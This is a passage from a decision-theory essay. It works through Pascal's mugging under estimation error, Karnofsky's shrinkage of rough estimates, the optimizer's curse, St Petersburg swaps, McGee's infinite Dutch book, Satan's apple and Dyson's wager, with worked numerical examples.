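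Arnauld asks whether he would still accept such offers if he planned ahead. Pascal agrees to choose a plan now, by his present credences, and to bind himself to it. He doesn't know how tomorrow's mugger will look. One appearance might justify a credence of 10^−12 that the mugger will keep his word, and another only 10^−20. Let p be the credence that an appearance justifies and u the number of happy days the mugger then promises. The wallet is worth one happy day, so planning to pay a mugger who looks like that adds

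(chance of that appearance) × (p × u − 1)

to the plan's expected utility. The mugger always chooses u so that p × u is more than 1. Every such term is therefore positive, and the best plan is to pay every mugger.

Planning makes no difference here because Pascal assumes that he will judge tomorrow's evidence correctly, which Arnauld doubts. It is hard to see a face clearly in a dark alley, and harder still to tell a probability of 10^−16 from one of 10^−19. If the mugger promises 10^18 days, the offer is worth 100 wallets at the first probability and a tenth of a wallet at the second.

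### Trusting the mugger who looks less honest

Pascal starts with a simple model of his mistakes. The appearance of half the muggers justifies a credence of 10^−16, and that of the other half justifies only 10^−20. Pascal can't tell them apart, so his estimate is 10^−16 or 10^−20 with equal probability, whichever kind he meets. The mugger asks for his estimate and promises 1.5 divided by it, so the offer always looks to Pascal like an expected 50% profit.

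Since the estimate carries no information about the mugger, the average credence that the evidence justifies is the same after either estimate:

½ × 10^−16 + ½ × 10^−20 = 5.0005 × 10^−17

Multiplying this by the promise gives what each offer is worth by Pascal's present credences.

| Pascal's estimate | Days promised | Worth of the offer in happy days | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | about 0.75 | refuse |
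| 10^−20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | about 7,500 | pay |

Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the mugger who strikes him as more honest and pay the one who strikes him as less honest, which he admits seems bizarre. The plan makes sense because his estimate affects how much the mugger promises but is unrelated to whether the mugger will keep the promise. A low estimate leads the mugger to promise 10,000 times as much, with the same real chance of delivery. When Pascal's estimate is 10^−20, the offer is worth 1.5 days if the estimate is correct and 15,000 days if it is 10,000 times too low.

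The plan saves him very little. If he paid every mugger, he would lose an average of a quarter of a happy day each time his estimate was high, or an eighth of a day per meeting. The plan also protects him only from muggers who offer small returns. If they offered a hundredfold return, as the first one did, the offer would be worth about 50 days even after a high estimate, and he should pay them all.

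### Correcting the estimate on the spot

Pascal has an objection to this model. If he knows that his estimates are worthless, he shouldn't believe them when he meets the mugger. He should keep the credence he started with, about 5 × 10^−17, no matter how the mugger looks. More generally, Pascal should treat his own estimate as evidence and ask how likely the mugger is to be honest, given that Pascal arrived at it.

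This would remove both the strange result and the protection. Pascal would tell every mugger that his credence is 5 × 10^−17, and each would promise 3 × 10^16 days. The offer would then be worth 1.5 days by his present credences, so he should plan to accept it every time. Planning for error helps only if the credence Pascal names still contains some of that error.

Arnauld replies that some error will usually remain. Pascal has some ability to judge people, so he should let a mugger's appearance change his mind somewhat, and he can misjudge how much. He can also misapply a rule for correcting his estimates. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it also means the two-type model is too simple, because it treats his judgments as pure noise.

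### Errors of several orders of magnitude

Arnauld's second model measures credences by log odds, the base-10 logarithm of p/(1 − p). For a tiny credence, this is practically the same as the exponent, so 10^−16 has log odds of about −16. Pascal's errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, on this scale, so his credence is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

Such errors make the average estimate too high, even though they sound unbiased. The average of 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 is 3.7 × 10^−15, nearly four times the middle value. If the errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, Pascal's average estimate is about 14 times the correct credence. Arnauld takes this as a principled reason for expecting people to overestimate very small probabilities and for planning to scale their estimates down.

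In the example, Pascal's prior (what he expects before seeing the mugger) is a normal distribution centred on log odds of −16 with a standard deviation of 2. He is therefore about 95% sure that the correct credence lies between 10^−20 and 10^−12. The errors in his estimates have a standard deviation of 3 on the same scale. He then meets a mugger and estimates a credence of 10^−12.

The standard formula for combining a normal prior with a normal error gives the estimate a weight of 2²/(2² + 3²), or 4/13. Pascal's estimate is 4 above the centre of the prior, so the new centre is

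−16 + 4/13 × 4 = −14.77

The remaining variance is (2² × 3²)/(2² + 3²) = 2.77. The median for the correct credence is therefore 10^−14.77, about 590 times lower than Pascal's estimate.

Expected utility depends on the mean, however. When the base-10 logarithm of a quantity has a normal distribution with centre m and variance v, the mean of the quantity is 10^(m + 1.151v), where 1.151 is half the natural logarithm of 10. Here the exponent is

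−14.77 + 1.151 × 2.77 = −11.58

The mean is therefore about 2.6 × 10^−12. Pascal should multiply his estimate by 2.6, so he should pay a mugger who offers a hundredfold return.

In Russell's draft, Arnauld instead tells Pascal to divide the estimate by 225 and refuse the hundredfold offer, but the stated numbers don't support this. The discount of 225 and the draft's figures for estimates of 10^−10 and 10^−20 all fit a prior centred on −20 instead of −16, so the mistake is probably in the prior's centre. Keeping the centre at −16 but changing the standard deviation to 1 would also give a discount of 225.

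| Centre of prior | Standard deviation of prior | Median after an estimate of 10^−12 | Mean | Change to the estimate | Worth of a hundredfold offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | 2 | 1.7 × 10^−15 | 2.6 × 10^−12 | multiply by 2.6 | 262 wallets |
| −16 | 1 | 2.5 × 10^−16 | 2.7 × 10^−15 | divide by 366 | 0.27 |
| −20 | 2 | 2.9 × 10^−18 | 4.5 × 10^−15 | divide by 224 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the mean is far above the median because half of it comes from the possibility, with a probability of only about 1 in 16,000, that the evidence justifies a credence above about 1 in 250 million. There is a 68% chance that a correct reading of the evidence would make the hundredfold offer worth less than the wallet. By the standard of expected utility, Pascal should still hand over the wallet, for the same reason that he would buy a raffle ticket that will probably lose.

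In both of Russell's models, Pascal should scale an estimate down only if it is higher than the mean credence he had before he met the mugger. With the prior in the first row, that mean was 4 × 10^−12, so an estimate of 10^−12 was lower than he should have expected on average. With the priors in the other two rows, the mean was below 2 × 10^−15, so the same estimate was surprisingly high.

Pascal also prefers dishonest-looking muggers again, this time more strongly. With the prior in the first row, he should multiply an estimate of 10^−20 by about 900,000, and so should pay a mugger whose offer seems to be worth a ten-thousandth of his wallet.

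None of these discounts protects Pascal from the mugger. However large his errors, the corrected figure can only move towards the mean of his prior, never below it. With the prior in the second row, this limits the discount on an estimate of 10^−12 to a factor of about 700. A mugger who knows this can offer a thousandfold return. Arnauld concedes that allowing for mistakes changes how large a reward has to be, but some rewards will always be large enough.

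The correction is also very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows. Doubling the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 2 turns a discount of 366 into an increase of 2.6. A weather forecaster can compare thousands of past forecasts with what happened, but no such record exists for promises with a 10^−16 chance of coming true. Pascal may be no better at estimating how widely these credences vary than at estimating one of them.

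### Shrinking rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a stronger correction in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argues that people should move a rough estimate towards what they would have expected without it, and move it further the rougher it is.

The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate used a simple version of this, treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews scored 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored 4.70. The second beer ranks higher despite its lower raw average because there is much better evidence that it is good.

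Karnofsky applies the same idea to Pascal's mugging. Suppose experience suggests that the value of an action follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Somebody claims that a particular action has a value of X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is then

X/(X² + 1)

A claim of 1 has an adjusted value of 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 100 about 0.01. Beyond a certain point, the adjusted value falls as the mugger promises more. Karnofsky contrasts this with the apparently cautious reply that the claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless. That reply still values the offer at 0.0001 times the claimed value, which a mugger can make as large as he likes by promising more.

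To be safe from Pascal's mugging, credence must eventually fall at least as fast as the promise grows, and the formula more than meets this condition. But this result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error had a standard deviation of 10 for every claim, the adjusted value would be X/101, and a large enough promise would succeed. It is reasonable to assume that wild claims have larger errors than modest ones, but the argument needs the error to keep growing without limit.

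The second assumption is that the prior has a normal distribution, which makes extreme values very rare. The chance that an action is worth 100 or more on Karnofsky's scale is about 1 in 10^2174. In the comments on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agrees that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, but denies that a normal or lognormal prior suits the mugger's case. Karnofsky considers such priors more reasonable in this case than Ord does. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm has a normal distribution, and Pascal's credence in Arnauld's second model is practically lognormal.

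The disagreement matters because the formula depends on these assumptions. If the prior and the errors are both lognormal, with standard deviations of two and three orders of magnitude as in Arnauld's example, each tenfold increase in the claim roughly doubles its adjusted value, so the mugger can win by promising enough. Karnofsky has shown how a person with a suitable prior can safely ignore extravagant claims, but not that everyone should have such a prior.

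The difference between a median and a mean led to a mistake here too. A reader named Guy Srinivasan pointed out that the mathematics behind the post described an error whose logarithm averaged 0 but whose own mean was 1, which is impossible for a lognormal error with any spread. If the logarithm averages 0, the median is 1 and the mean is higher. He repeated the calculations with a mean of 1 and still found that very uncertain measurements rarely justify large final estimates. This supports shrinking rough estimates in ordinary cases, where someone is trying to measure an action's value rather than choosing a number to overcome the adjustment.

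Karnofsky doubts that people can usually calculate expected value correctly with an explicit formula, because they can't write down everything their experience tells them. He would rather combine calculations with judgment and look for several independent reasons that support the same conclusion. He isn't rejecting expected value as a goal. As Ord observes, a person who shrinks a rough estimate is trying to calculate the expected value correctly.

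### The best of many noisy offers

So far Pascal has judged one offer at a time. If he compares many and picks the one that looks best, he will probably overestimate it, even if each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54, and with thirty about 2. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate expects a gain and gets nothing, because that estimate tends to have a large positive error.

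Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average error can't be negative. Call the option with the highest estimate A and the option with the highest true value B. A's error is its estimate minus its true value. B's true value is at least as high as A's, so subtracting B's true value instead can't make the difference larger. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, so replacing it with B's estimate can't make the difference larger either. The result is B's own error, which averages 0 because the estimates are unbiased. A's error must therefore average at least 0.

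The curse is weaker when one option is clearly better than the others. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, people who pick the highest estimate choose correctly 73% of the time and are disappointed by an average of 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally gave 0.22 for this case, but in a 2007 correction they attributed that figure to a simulation error. The curse therefore shrinks more slowly than their paper suggested.

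The option with the highest estimate can still be the best one available. The statistician Andrew Gelman emphasises in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the problem is an overly optimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad decision. If every estimate is equally rough and every option has the same prior, shrinking them all leaves their order unchanged.

The ranking of options can change when some estimates are much rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among thirty charitable projects. Their true effects all came from the same distribution, with a mean of 0 lives saved per million dollars and a standard deviation of 100. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for fifteen well-studied projects and 200 for fifteen speculative ones. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, but in most of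 those cases a well-studied project was the better choice. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate from all thirty.

Smith and Winkler propose the same kind of adjustment as Karnofsky. In titotal's simulation, the adjustment multiplies the estimates for well-studied projects by 0.8 and those for speculative ones by 0.2. Ranking projects by the adjusted estimates did better than always choosing the top speculative project or always choosing the top well-studied one. But titotal had set the distributions and so knew the right weights. A real evaluator has to guess them, and a bad guess adds another error.

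The result also depends on the true effects of the two kinds of project varying equally. If the speculative projects' effects varied four times as much, their estimates would deserve the same weight as the others. The simulation therefore shows only that a high estimate is weak evidence when errors are larger than the real differences between projects, not that speculative projects are worse.

### When the offerer chooses what to show

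An offerer can exploit the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten muggers all deserve a credence of 10^−16, Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and the gang sends whichever mugger will look most honest to him. Pascal's estimate for that mugger will be too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, or 4.6 orders of magnitude. If the mugger then offers what looks like a 50% profit, the offer is typically worth about 0.00004 of the wallet. Pascal sees only one mugger, so he may not realise that the gang has rejected nine others.

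A mugger who can promise anything hardly needs this trick, since he can make up for a low estimate with a larger promise. The trick is more useful to a swindler whose promises have to stay believable. A fund manager who tests thirty investment strategies and advertises only the most successful can make an ordinary record look impressive without inventing any numbers. To correct for this, the customer needs to know how many strategies the manager tested.

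The gang could also exploit Pascal's plan to trust muggers who look dishonest. Under the two-type model, an estimate of 10^−20 was good news because half of these muggers deserved 10^−16. If the gang learns his plan, it can send dishonest-looking muggers who have no chance of keeping their word. An offer of 1.5 × 10^20 days stops being worth the wallet once fewer than about 1 in 15,000 of the muggers who look like this deserve a credence of 10^−16. Pascal would then have a good reason to change his plan, but the gang could promise ten times as much.

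*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2025) applies the idea that opposite possibilities cancel to what the mugger chooses to mention. It argues that a taker can discount a tiny chance of a great reward if refusing might bring many similar rewards that nobody has mentioned. Like other appeals to cancellation, this works only if the possible rewards of accepting and refusing match very closely.

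### What a refusal gives up

Pascal could bind himself to refuse every mugger, whatever his estimate. In the two-type model with a 50% apparent profit, this gives up about 3,750 expected happy days per meeting compared with the best plan, which is to pay only after a low estimate. He gets a low estimate half the time, and paying then gains him almost 7,500 days on average.

Over a thousand meetings, the refuser keeps about 500 wallets that the planner would have handed over. The chance that even one of those payments would have brought a reward is about 1 in 40 trillion. A person who cares about what will almost certainly happen has an obvious reason to refuse. But Pascal has agreed to judge plans by expected utility, and by that standard refusing everyone is far worse. The possibility of misjudging an offer doesn't change this, since the calculation already includes it.

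The log-odds model shows more clearly what a strict refuser gives up. Under the first prior in the table above, if his estimate is 10^−12 and the offer is hundredfold, a correct reading of the evidence would justify a credence above 1 in 250 million in about 1 such meeting in 16,000. The promise of 10^14 days would then be worth more than 400,000 wallets. He turns this offer down along with all the others because he can't tell which meeting it is.

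Pascal can't defend refusing everyone merely by pointing out that he makes mistakes. He needs another reason, such as an upper limit on the value of happy days.

Allowing for error is much more useful when the reward is fixed. At the end of the dialogue, Arnauld imagines people choosing between nets that reliably protect children from fever and machines that would help far more people if they worked. Nobody is raising the promise to overcome their doubts, so a discount of 366 could be enough to make the nets the better choice. But if their estimate for the machines were surprisingly low, by the same reasoning they might need to raise it.

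## A series of favourable bets that loses in every outcome

One of Pascal's muggers might keep his word, but a series of bets can also be designed so that anyone who accepts them all ends up with less however the coin falls. This is possible even if the coin is fair, everyone agrees on the odds, and every bet has a positive expected value. These bets exploit the same feature as the St Petersburg game, whose expected value is infinite although every prize is finite.

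### A ticket with no fair price

Nicolaus Bernoulli devised the game, and Daniel Bernoulli published it in 1738 in the proceedings of the St Petersburg Academy. A coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each extra toss needed. Half of all games pay $2, three-quarters pay $4 or less, and only 1 in 16 pays more than $25. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's guess that few people would pay even $25 to play. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic scale of utility makes the game worth only $4, but even on that scale its expected utility is infinite if the prizes are changed to $100, $10,000, $100 million and so on, each the square of the one before.

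Russell and Isaacs (2020) explain in *Infinite Prospects* that no price is exactly right for someone who values money linearly. A version that pays nothing after the first n tosses is worth n. The full game is never worse than this version and sometimes better, so it must be worth more than n, whatever n is. But the full game always pays a finite sum, so it can't be worth as much as something better than every finite sum. Any fixed price is therefore either too low or too high.

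An offerer can profit from this by charging a fee of 10 to exchange a ticket's winnings for a fresh ticket. Like the fanatic, the taker accepts the swap however much the first ticket has paid, so they can be certain before the first toss that they will pay 10 and end up with a ticket just like the one they have. If the first ticket paid 4, the fresh one has a 1-in-8 chance of paying more than the 14 they gave up. With a fee of a million instead, the chance is 1 in 524,288, and the swap is a deathtrap deal for anyone who can't spare a million. Once the new ticket has paid out, the offerer can propose another swap.

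The same preferences cause trouble even when the offerer isn't trying to cheat anyone. Russell and Isaacs imagine a woman called Lin who owns a St Petersburg ticket, A. A stranger offers her another ticket, B, plus $100 in exchange for A. Lin spends $50 on a car to the stranger's house, but on the doorstep she learns that B has paid $16. Ticket A is still unresolved, so she values it at more than $116 and goes home without trading. She would have done the same whatever B had paid, so in every outcome she ends up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home.

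Many people find it obvious that if you would prefer one option whatever the answer to a question, you should prefer it before learning the answer. Lin's preferences break this principle. The statistician Leonard Savage made a version of it, the sure-thing principle, central to his theory of rational choice. His version covers questions with finitely many possible answers, and Russell and Isaacs extend it to infinitely many. Lin would prefer B if she learned what A had paid, and A if she learned what B had paid, whatever the answer in each case. The extended principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

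The two-envelope paradox involves similar reasoning. *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (Chalmers, 2002) describes a version in which one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. A person whose envelope contains x reasons that the other is equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, an average of 1.25x, and so wants to switch. Someone holding the other envelope could argue the same way. *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) traces such arguments to one of three faults: a formal mistake such as equivocation, neglect of uncertainty about the unit of measurement, or an invalid decision rule. The arithmetic in the St Petersburg swap is correct, so the fault must lie either in Lin's preferences or in the principle that rules them out.

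### Bets that cancel one another's wins

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee published a general result: a series of bets that each look good can lead anyone with unbounded utility into a certain loss. Decision theorists call such a series a Dutch book. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, retell it with a coin that someone tosses until it lands heads:

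- Bet 1 wins 3 if the first heads comes on toss 1, and loses 1 if the coin never lands heads, which has a probability of zero.
- Bet 2 loses 4 if the first heads comes on toss 1, and wins 9 if it comes on toss 2.
- Bet 3 loses 10 if it comes on toss 2, and wins 21 if it comes on toss 3.

The series continues in the same way, with each win slightly more than twice the loss on the same bet. The expected values are 1.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, all positive. But someone who accepts every bet loses exactly 1 whatever happens. For example, if the first heads comes on toss 3, they win 21 on the third bet and lose 22 on the fourth.

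The amounts are in units of utility, so the taker doesn't have to value money linearly. The offerer only needs to find prizes that are worth enough to the taker, and these always exist if the taker's utility has no upper limit. The offerer doesn't need to threaten anything terrible, because each large loss only cancels an earlier win. Wherever the series stops, the taker loses at most one unit in total, though that unit could be everything the taker owns.

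A series with simpler numbers makes the pattern easier to see. Let N be the toss on which the first heads comes. Bet k loses 3^k if N = k, wins 2.5 × 3^k if N = k + 1, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is

−3^k/2^k + (2.5 × 3^k)/2^(k+1) = 0.25 × 1.5^k

This is always positive, and it grows with k.

| | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −3 | +7.5 | 0 | 0 |
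| Bet 2 | 0 | −9 | +22.5 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | 0 | −27 | +67.5 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −81 |
| All bets together | −3 | −1.5 | −4.5 | −13.5 |

Although each row is a good bet, the payoffs in every column add up to a loss. If N is 2 or more, the taker wins 2.5 × 3^(N−1) on one bet and loses 3^N on the next, for a net loss of 0.5 × 3^(N−1).

The taker comes close to certain loss long before the series becomes infinite.

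| Bets accepted | Expected gain | Chance of a loss | Only winning outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 1 in 2 | 7.5, with a chance of 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 3 in 4 | 22.5, 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 31 in 32 | 607.5, 1 in 64 |
| 10 | 42.5 | 1,023 in 1,024 | 147,622.5, 1 in 2,048 |
| 20 | 2,493 | all but 1 in 1,048,576 | 8.7 billion, 1 in 2,097,152 |

After ten bets, the taker wins only if the first heads comes on toss 11. If it comes later, they break even. The eleventh bet turns the win on toss 11 into a loss and creates a new win on toss 12, which is three times as large and half as likely. Each further bet moves the only winning outcome one toss later in the same way.

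No single bet has to look dangerous. The tenth, taken alone, has no effect 2,045 times out of 2,048. The danger comes from combining it with the other nine, just as the devil's tickets became deadly through many small increases in risk.

If the taker stops after any finite number of bets, adding up the table by rows or by columns gives the same positive total, because no later bet cancels the last win. If there is no last bet, every win is cancelled by a later bet. The separate expected gains then add up to infinity, but the package as a whole has an infinitely negative expected value, so maximising the expected value of each bet no longer maximises that of the whole package.

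A ceiling on utility prevents the certain loss, because eventually no prize is worth enough to justify the next bet. But the ceiling may take effect too late to help much. With a ceiling of a million units, someone offered McGee's bets would accept 18 of them, which would give them a 1-in-262,144 chance of winning and almost certainly lose them one unit.

### Satan's apple

An infinite series of good choices can also turn out badly even when no chance is involved. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat every piece she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. She would like more apple, but she cares much more about staying.

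Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns values and times to the story. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to Eve, the next is worth 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. Expulsion has a value of -10 for her. Satan offers the first piece after one minute and halves the wait before each later piece, so he has offered every piece within two minutes.

Eve considers the first piece. Whether she is expelled depends only on whether she takes infinitely many of the others, so taking this one makes her better off by 1/2 either way. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She could have had 0 by taking none, or almost 1 by taking only the first twenty.

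A ceiling on utility doesn't help Eve, since the whole apple is worth only 1. It doesn't prevent endless postponement either. Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes* describes someone who can never have more than $1 worth of utility. They receive 50 cents, then an offer to exchange it for 75 cents tomorrow, then an offer to exchange that for 87.5 cents the day after, and so on. If they accept every exchange, they never collect anything.

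However, the apple is dangerous to Eve only if the series of offers is infinite, whereas the bets are ruinous even in a short series. If the offers stop after a thousand pieces, Eve is still in the Garden and has eaten almost the whole apple. After a thousand of the bets in the table, the taker has about a 1 in 10^301 chance of not having lost.

### Binding as a cure

Arntzenius and colleagues recommend that Eve choose a whole pattern of pieces at once, if she can. No pattern is best, because she could always add one more piece to any finite number, but many are good. She might bind herself to take the first million pieces and no more. Each piece is worth taking on its own, but that doesn't oblige her to choose a pattern that includes them all.

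They conclude that if Eve can't bind herself, and is sure that taking one piece won't influence what she does about the others, she is rationally required to take every piece. Resolving to stop at a million won't help, because she will still have a good reason to take the next piece. In their view she is unlucky rather than irrational, because the situation harms people who can't bind themselves.

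The binding must also be perfect. Suppose Eve resolves to refuse every piece after the millionth, but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in each time. Over infinitely many offers, she will give in infinitely often with probability 1, so willpower is a poor model of the binding she needs. Meacham treats binding as an extra option that takes her straight to the result of a chosen plan, much as an irrevocable contract would.

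The underlying idea, which he calls the Binding Principle, is that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it affects only people who can't bind themselves. He argues that we should reject this principle, and compares it to an earlier defence that relied on choosing at random between acts, which he also thinks fails. One reason to doubt the principle is that someone with circular preferences could also avoid losing money by binding themselves to refuse all trades, but few people would conclude that there is nothing wrong with such preferences.

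Binding helps a taker even less with the series of bets. They can avoid the certain loss by committing in advance to a finite number, but a larger number always has a higher expected value. A taker who commits to a thousand bets has an enormous expected gain but will almost certainly lose. Binding protects them from a deathtrap deal only if they have some other reason to choose a small number.

### Bad preferences or strange series

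McGee concluded that rational people must have bounded utility. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that an infinite Dutch book proves nothing, because a person who likes each bet in an infinite package needn't like the package. They give an example without any uncertainty. An endless line of friends is numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and friend n hands n dollars to the friend in front. Each friend receives one dollar more than they pay, so everyone ends up a dollar richer.

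They also show that the offerer could profit from people whose utility is bounded. He splits each of McGee's bets into many small ones, each with a possible loss of $1 and a possible gain of more than $2, and gives each to a different person. Each person has a favourable bet, but the group is certain to lose a dollar to him. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* argues that Eve's preferences show no obvious defect, yet an offerer could exploit them as if they were circular. It concludes that if none of the proposed solutions works, such examples show that money-pump arguments are invalid.

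In Yudkowsky's simpler version of McGee's problem, you name any whole number and receive that many dollars. Every number is worse than the next, but nobody would conclude that a rational person should refuse to name one and get nothing. He adds that if the value of the infinite series isn't the limit of the values of the finite ones, the right decision needn't be the limit of the right finite decisions. One commenter objects that this gives up the main attraction of expected value, which is that choosing the better option each time should lead to a good result overall.

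These replies work well against McGee's series, where every available plan is worse than some other plan, but not against the swap. Russell and Isaacs point out that Lin decides only whether to go and whether to trade once she is there, so she has finitely many plans. The one she follows is certain to turn out worse than staying at home, and no other plan is certain to turn out better than staying at home. Only the number of prizes the coin might produce is infinite. They say there is nothing strange about a question with infinitely many possible answers, since nobody has a finite list of everything they might see when they look out of a window.

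Arntzenius and colleagues also argue, about a related puzzle with two decisions, that each choice is reasonable when the person makes it and that nobody can be blamed for failing to control their later self. Russell and Isaacs answer that this defence would also excuse people who lose money through finitely many ordinary trades. It would therefore undermine a leading argument for Savage's original principle, and with it much of the case for expected utility. Russell and Isaacs also imagine that Lin has a friend with the same beliefs and values who has seen B's result but may only give advice. Lin knows in advance that the friend will advise against trading, but she would still rather commit herself to the trade than follow that advice.

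The swap is therefore better evidence against Lin's preferences than McGee's series is. It should persuade anyone who defends expected utility by showing that its critics will lose money, but it has much less force against someone who already rejects such arguments. In a related debate about probabilities, Lopez-Wild argues in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* that a standard objection to infinite Dutch books is too quick because it conflates different notions of convergence, so what such books can prove is still open.

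Russell and Isaacs's extended principle rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before. They don't conclude that value must have an ordinary ceiling. Under their principle, somebody can still care infinitely more about a trip to the aquarium than about a trip to the park, as long as the list of ever-better things ends somewhere. But the principle does rule out valuing years of life or lives saved in proportion to their number without limit, which is the view that makes most deathtrap deals attractive.

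### Nobody can pay for an infinite series

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is a liar, since nobody has an unlimited bank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people do sincerely offer bets they might be unable to cover. Still, a limit on the prize greatly lowers the game's value. If the largest prize is about $33.6 million, after 25 tosses, and longer runs pay nothing, the game is worth $25. Raising the largest prize to $1.1 trillion makes it worth only $40.

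This solves the problem with the swap. A taker whose ticket is worth $40 will exchange a $4 prize for a new ticket but will keep a $64 prize. They no longer pay the fee in every outcome, and they have a good reason when they do.

Nobody can finish making an infinite series of separate offers unless they can keep speeding up, as Satan does. The offerer could state all the bets at once by giving a formula for them, but then the taker could see that the package loses in every outcome, and maximising expected value would mean refusing it. The loss is certain only if the taker has to decide on one bet at a time and the offerer never runs out of bets.

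Near-certain loss requires much less. Suppose the unit in McGee's series is $100,000, the taker's life savings, and the offerer has a trillion dollars, enough to cover 21 bets. The taker then has a 1 in 2.1 million chance of winning about $629 billion and an equal chance of breaking even. In every other case, they lose their savings. The expected gain is almost $200,000, so someone who values money linearly accepts all 21 bets.

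The first of those bets, on its own, gave them an even chance of winning $300,000 with no real risk of losing anything, so its expected value was $150,000. The next 20 bets added less than $50,000 to this figure but made ruin almost certain. The whole package has all four marks of a deathtrap deal and involves no infinite quantities.

The practical reply also depends on the taker being certain that the bank is limited. If they think there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the offerer could pay any St Petersburg prize, the ticket's expected value is infinite again. Infinite expected values can also arise without an offerer. Ord (2025) notes in *Evaluating the Infinite* that if something faces a constant yearly risk of ending, and we think that risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some upper limit, its expected lifespan is infinite.

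### Ord's infinite numbers

Ordinary arithmetic gives every divergent total the same value, infinity. A St Petersburg ticket then has the same expected value as a coin toss for one, although the ticket is plainly better. Ord proposes using the hyperreal numbers, which include many infinite numbers of different sizes and follow the usual rules of algebra. He writes ω for the infinite number that corresponds to the sequence 1, 2, 3, …. Then 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω.

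To value a St Petersburg ticket, Ord goes through the possible amounts of utility in order and adds each one's contribution. Amounts of 2, 4, 8 and so on contribute 1 each, and all others contribute nothing. After the first n amounts, the total is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down. The ticket is therefore worth the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down. This is infinite but far smaller than ω, and a 50% chance of the ticket is worth half as much. The value depends on how the sum is arranged, since adding the contributions toss by toss gives ω instead.

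Ord's proposal allows comparisons between prospects that ordinary expected value can't distinguish, but it doesn't stop the swap. A fresh ticket is still worth more than every prize it could pay, so the taker still gives up any finite prize, plus any finite fee, to get one. Ord accepts this. His theory would let someone trade a guaranteed outcome with the ticket's infinite value for the ticket itself, though they would certainly regret it once they saw the result. Denying that a guaranteed outcome can have such a value would avoid this, but it would conflict with his treatment of infinite time and space. His best guess is that we should give up this version of the sure-thing principle in infinite cases, which he considers a drawback.

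He doesn't claim to solve puzzles about endless choices, such as Eve's. The proposal makes no difference to the 21 bets, whose values are all finite, but it weakens one common argument for bounded utility, that unbounded utility leads to infinite values nobody can compare. Someone who wants to reject Lin's preferences now has to rely on the certain loss instead.

Ord also acknowledges that his theory is fanatical, because any real chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, beats every finite good. He suspects that the remedy is to limit what morality can demand, rather than to change how we value such options. A person would then sometimes be allowed to choose an option that is not the best.

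## The charity that will almost certainly achieve nothing

An offer can have all four marks of a deathtrap deal even if nobody is trying to cheat. Wilkinson describes a donor who has $2,000 and two honest charities to choose from. One distributes mosquito nets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria with the money. The other researches how to run computations on positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, our descendants might use positronium to run blissful minds for ever. There is a tiny chance that this would happen only if the donor gave the $2,000 to the second charity, in which case the donation would bring infinitely many good lives into existence.

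Wilkinson calls the choice Dyson's wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who argued that a computer could run forever on finite energy if it hibernated from time to time. Treating the nets' benefit as certain is a simplification. Wilkinson cites a 2019 GiveWell estimate that a leading net charity prevented one young child's death for about every $3,710 donated.

The same problem arises with a finite number of lives. Suppose the research has a 1 in 10^100 chance of success and would create 10^103 good lives. Its expected value is then 1,000 lives, compared with one for the nets. But giving to the research will almost certainly result in fewer good lives, which is the donor's own measure, because the research will fail and someone the nets would have saved will die of malaria. That harm is just as irreversible when it falls on a stranger instead of the donor.

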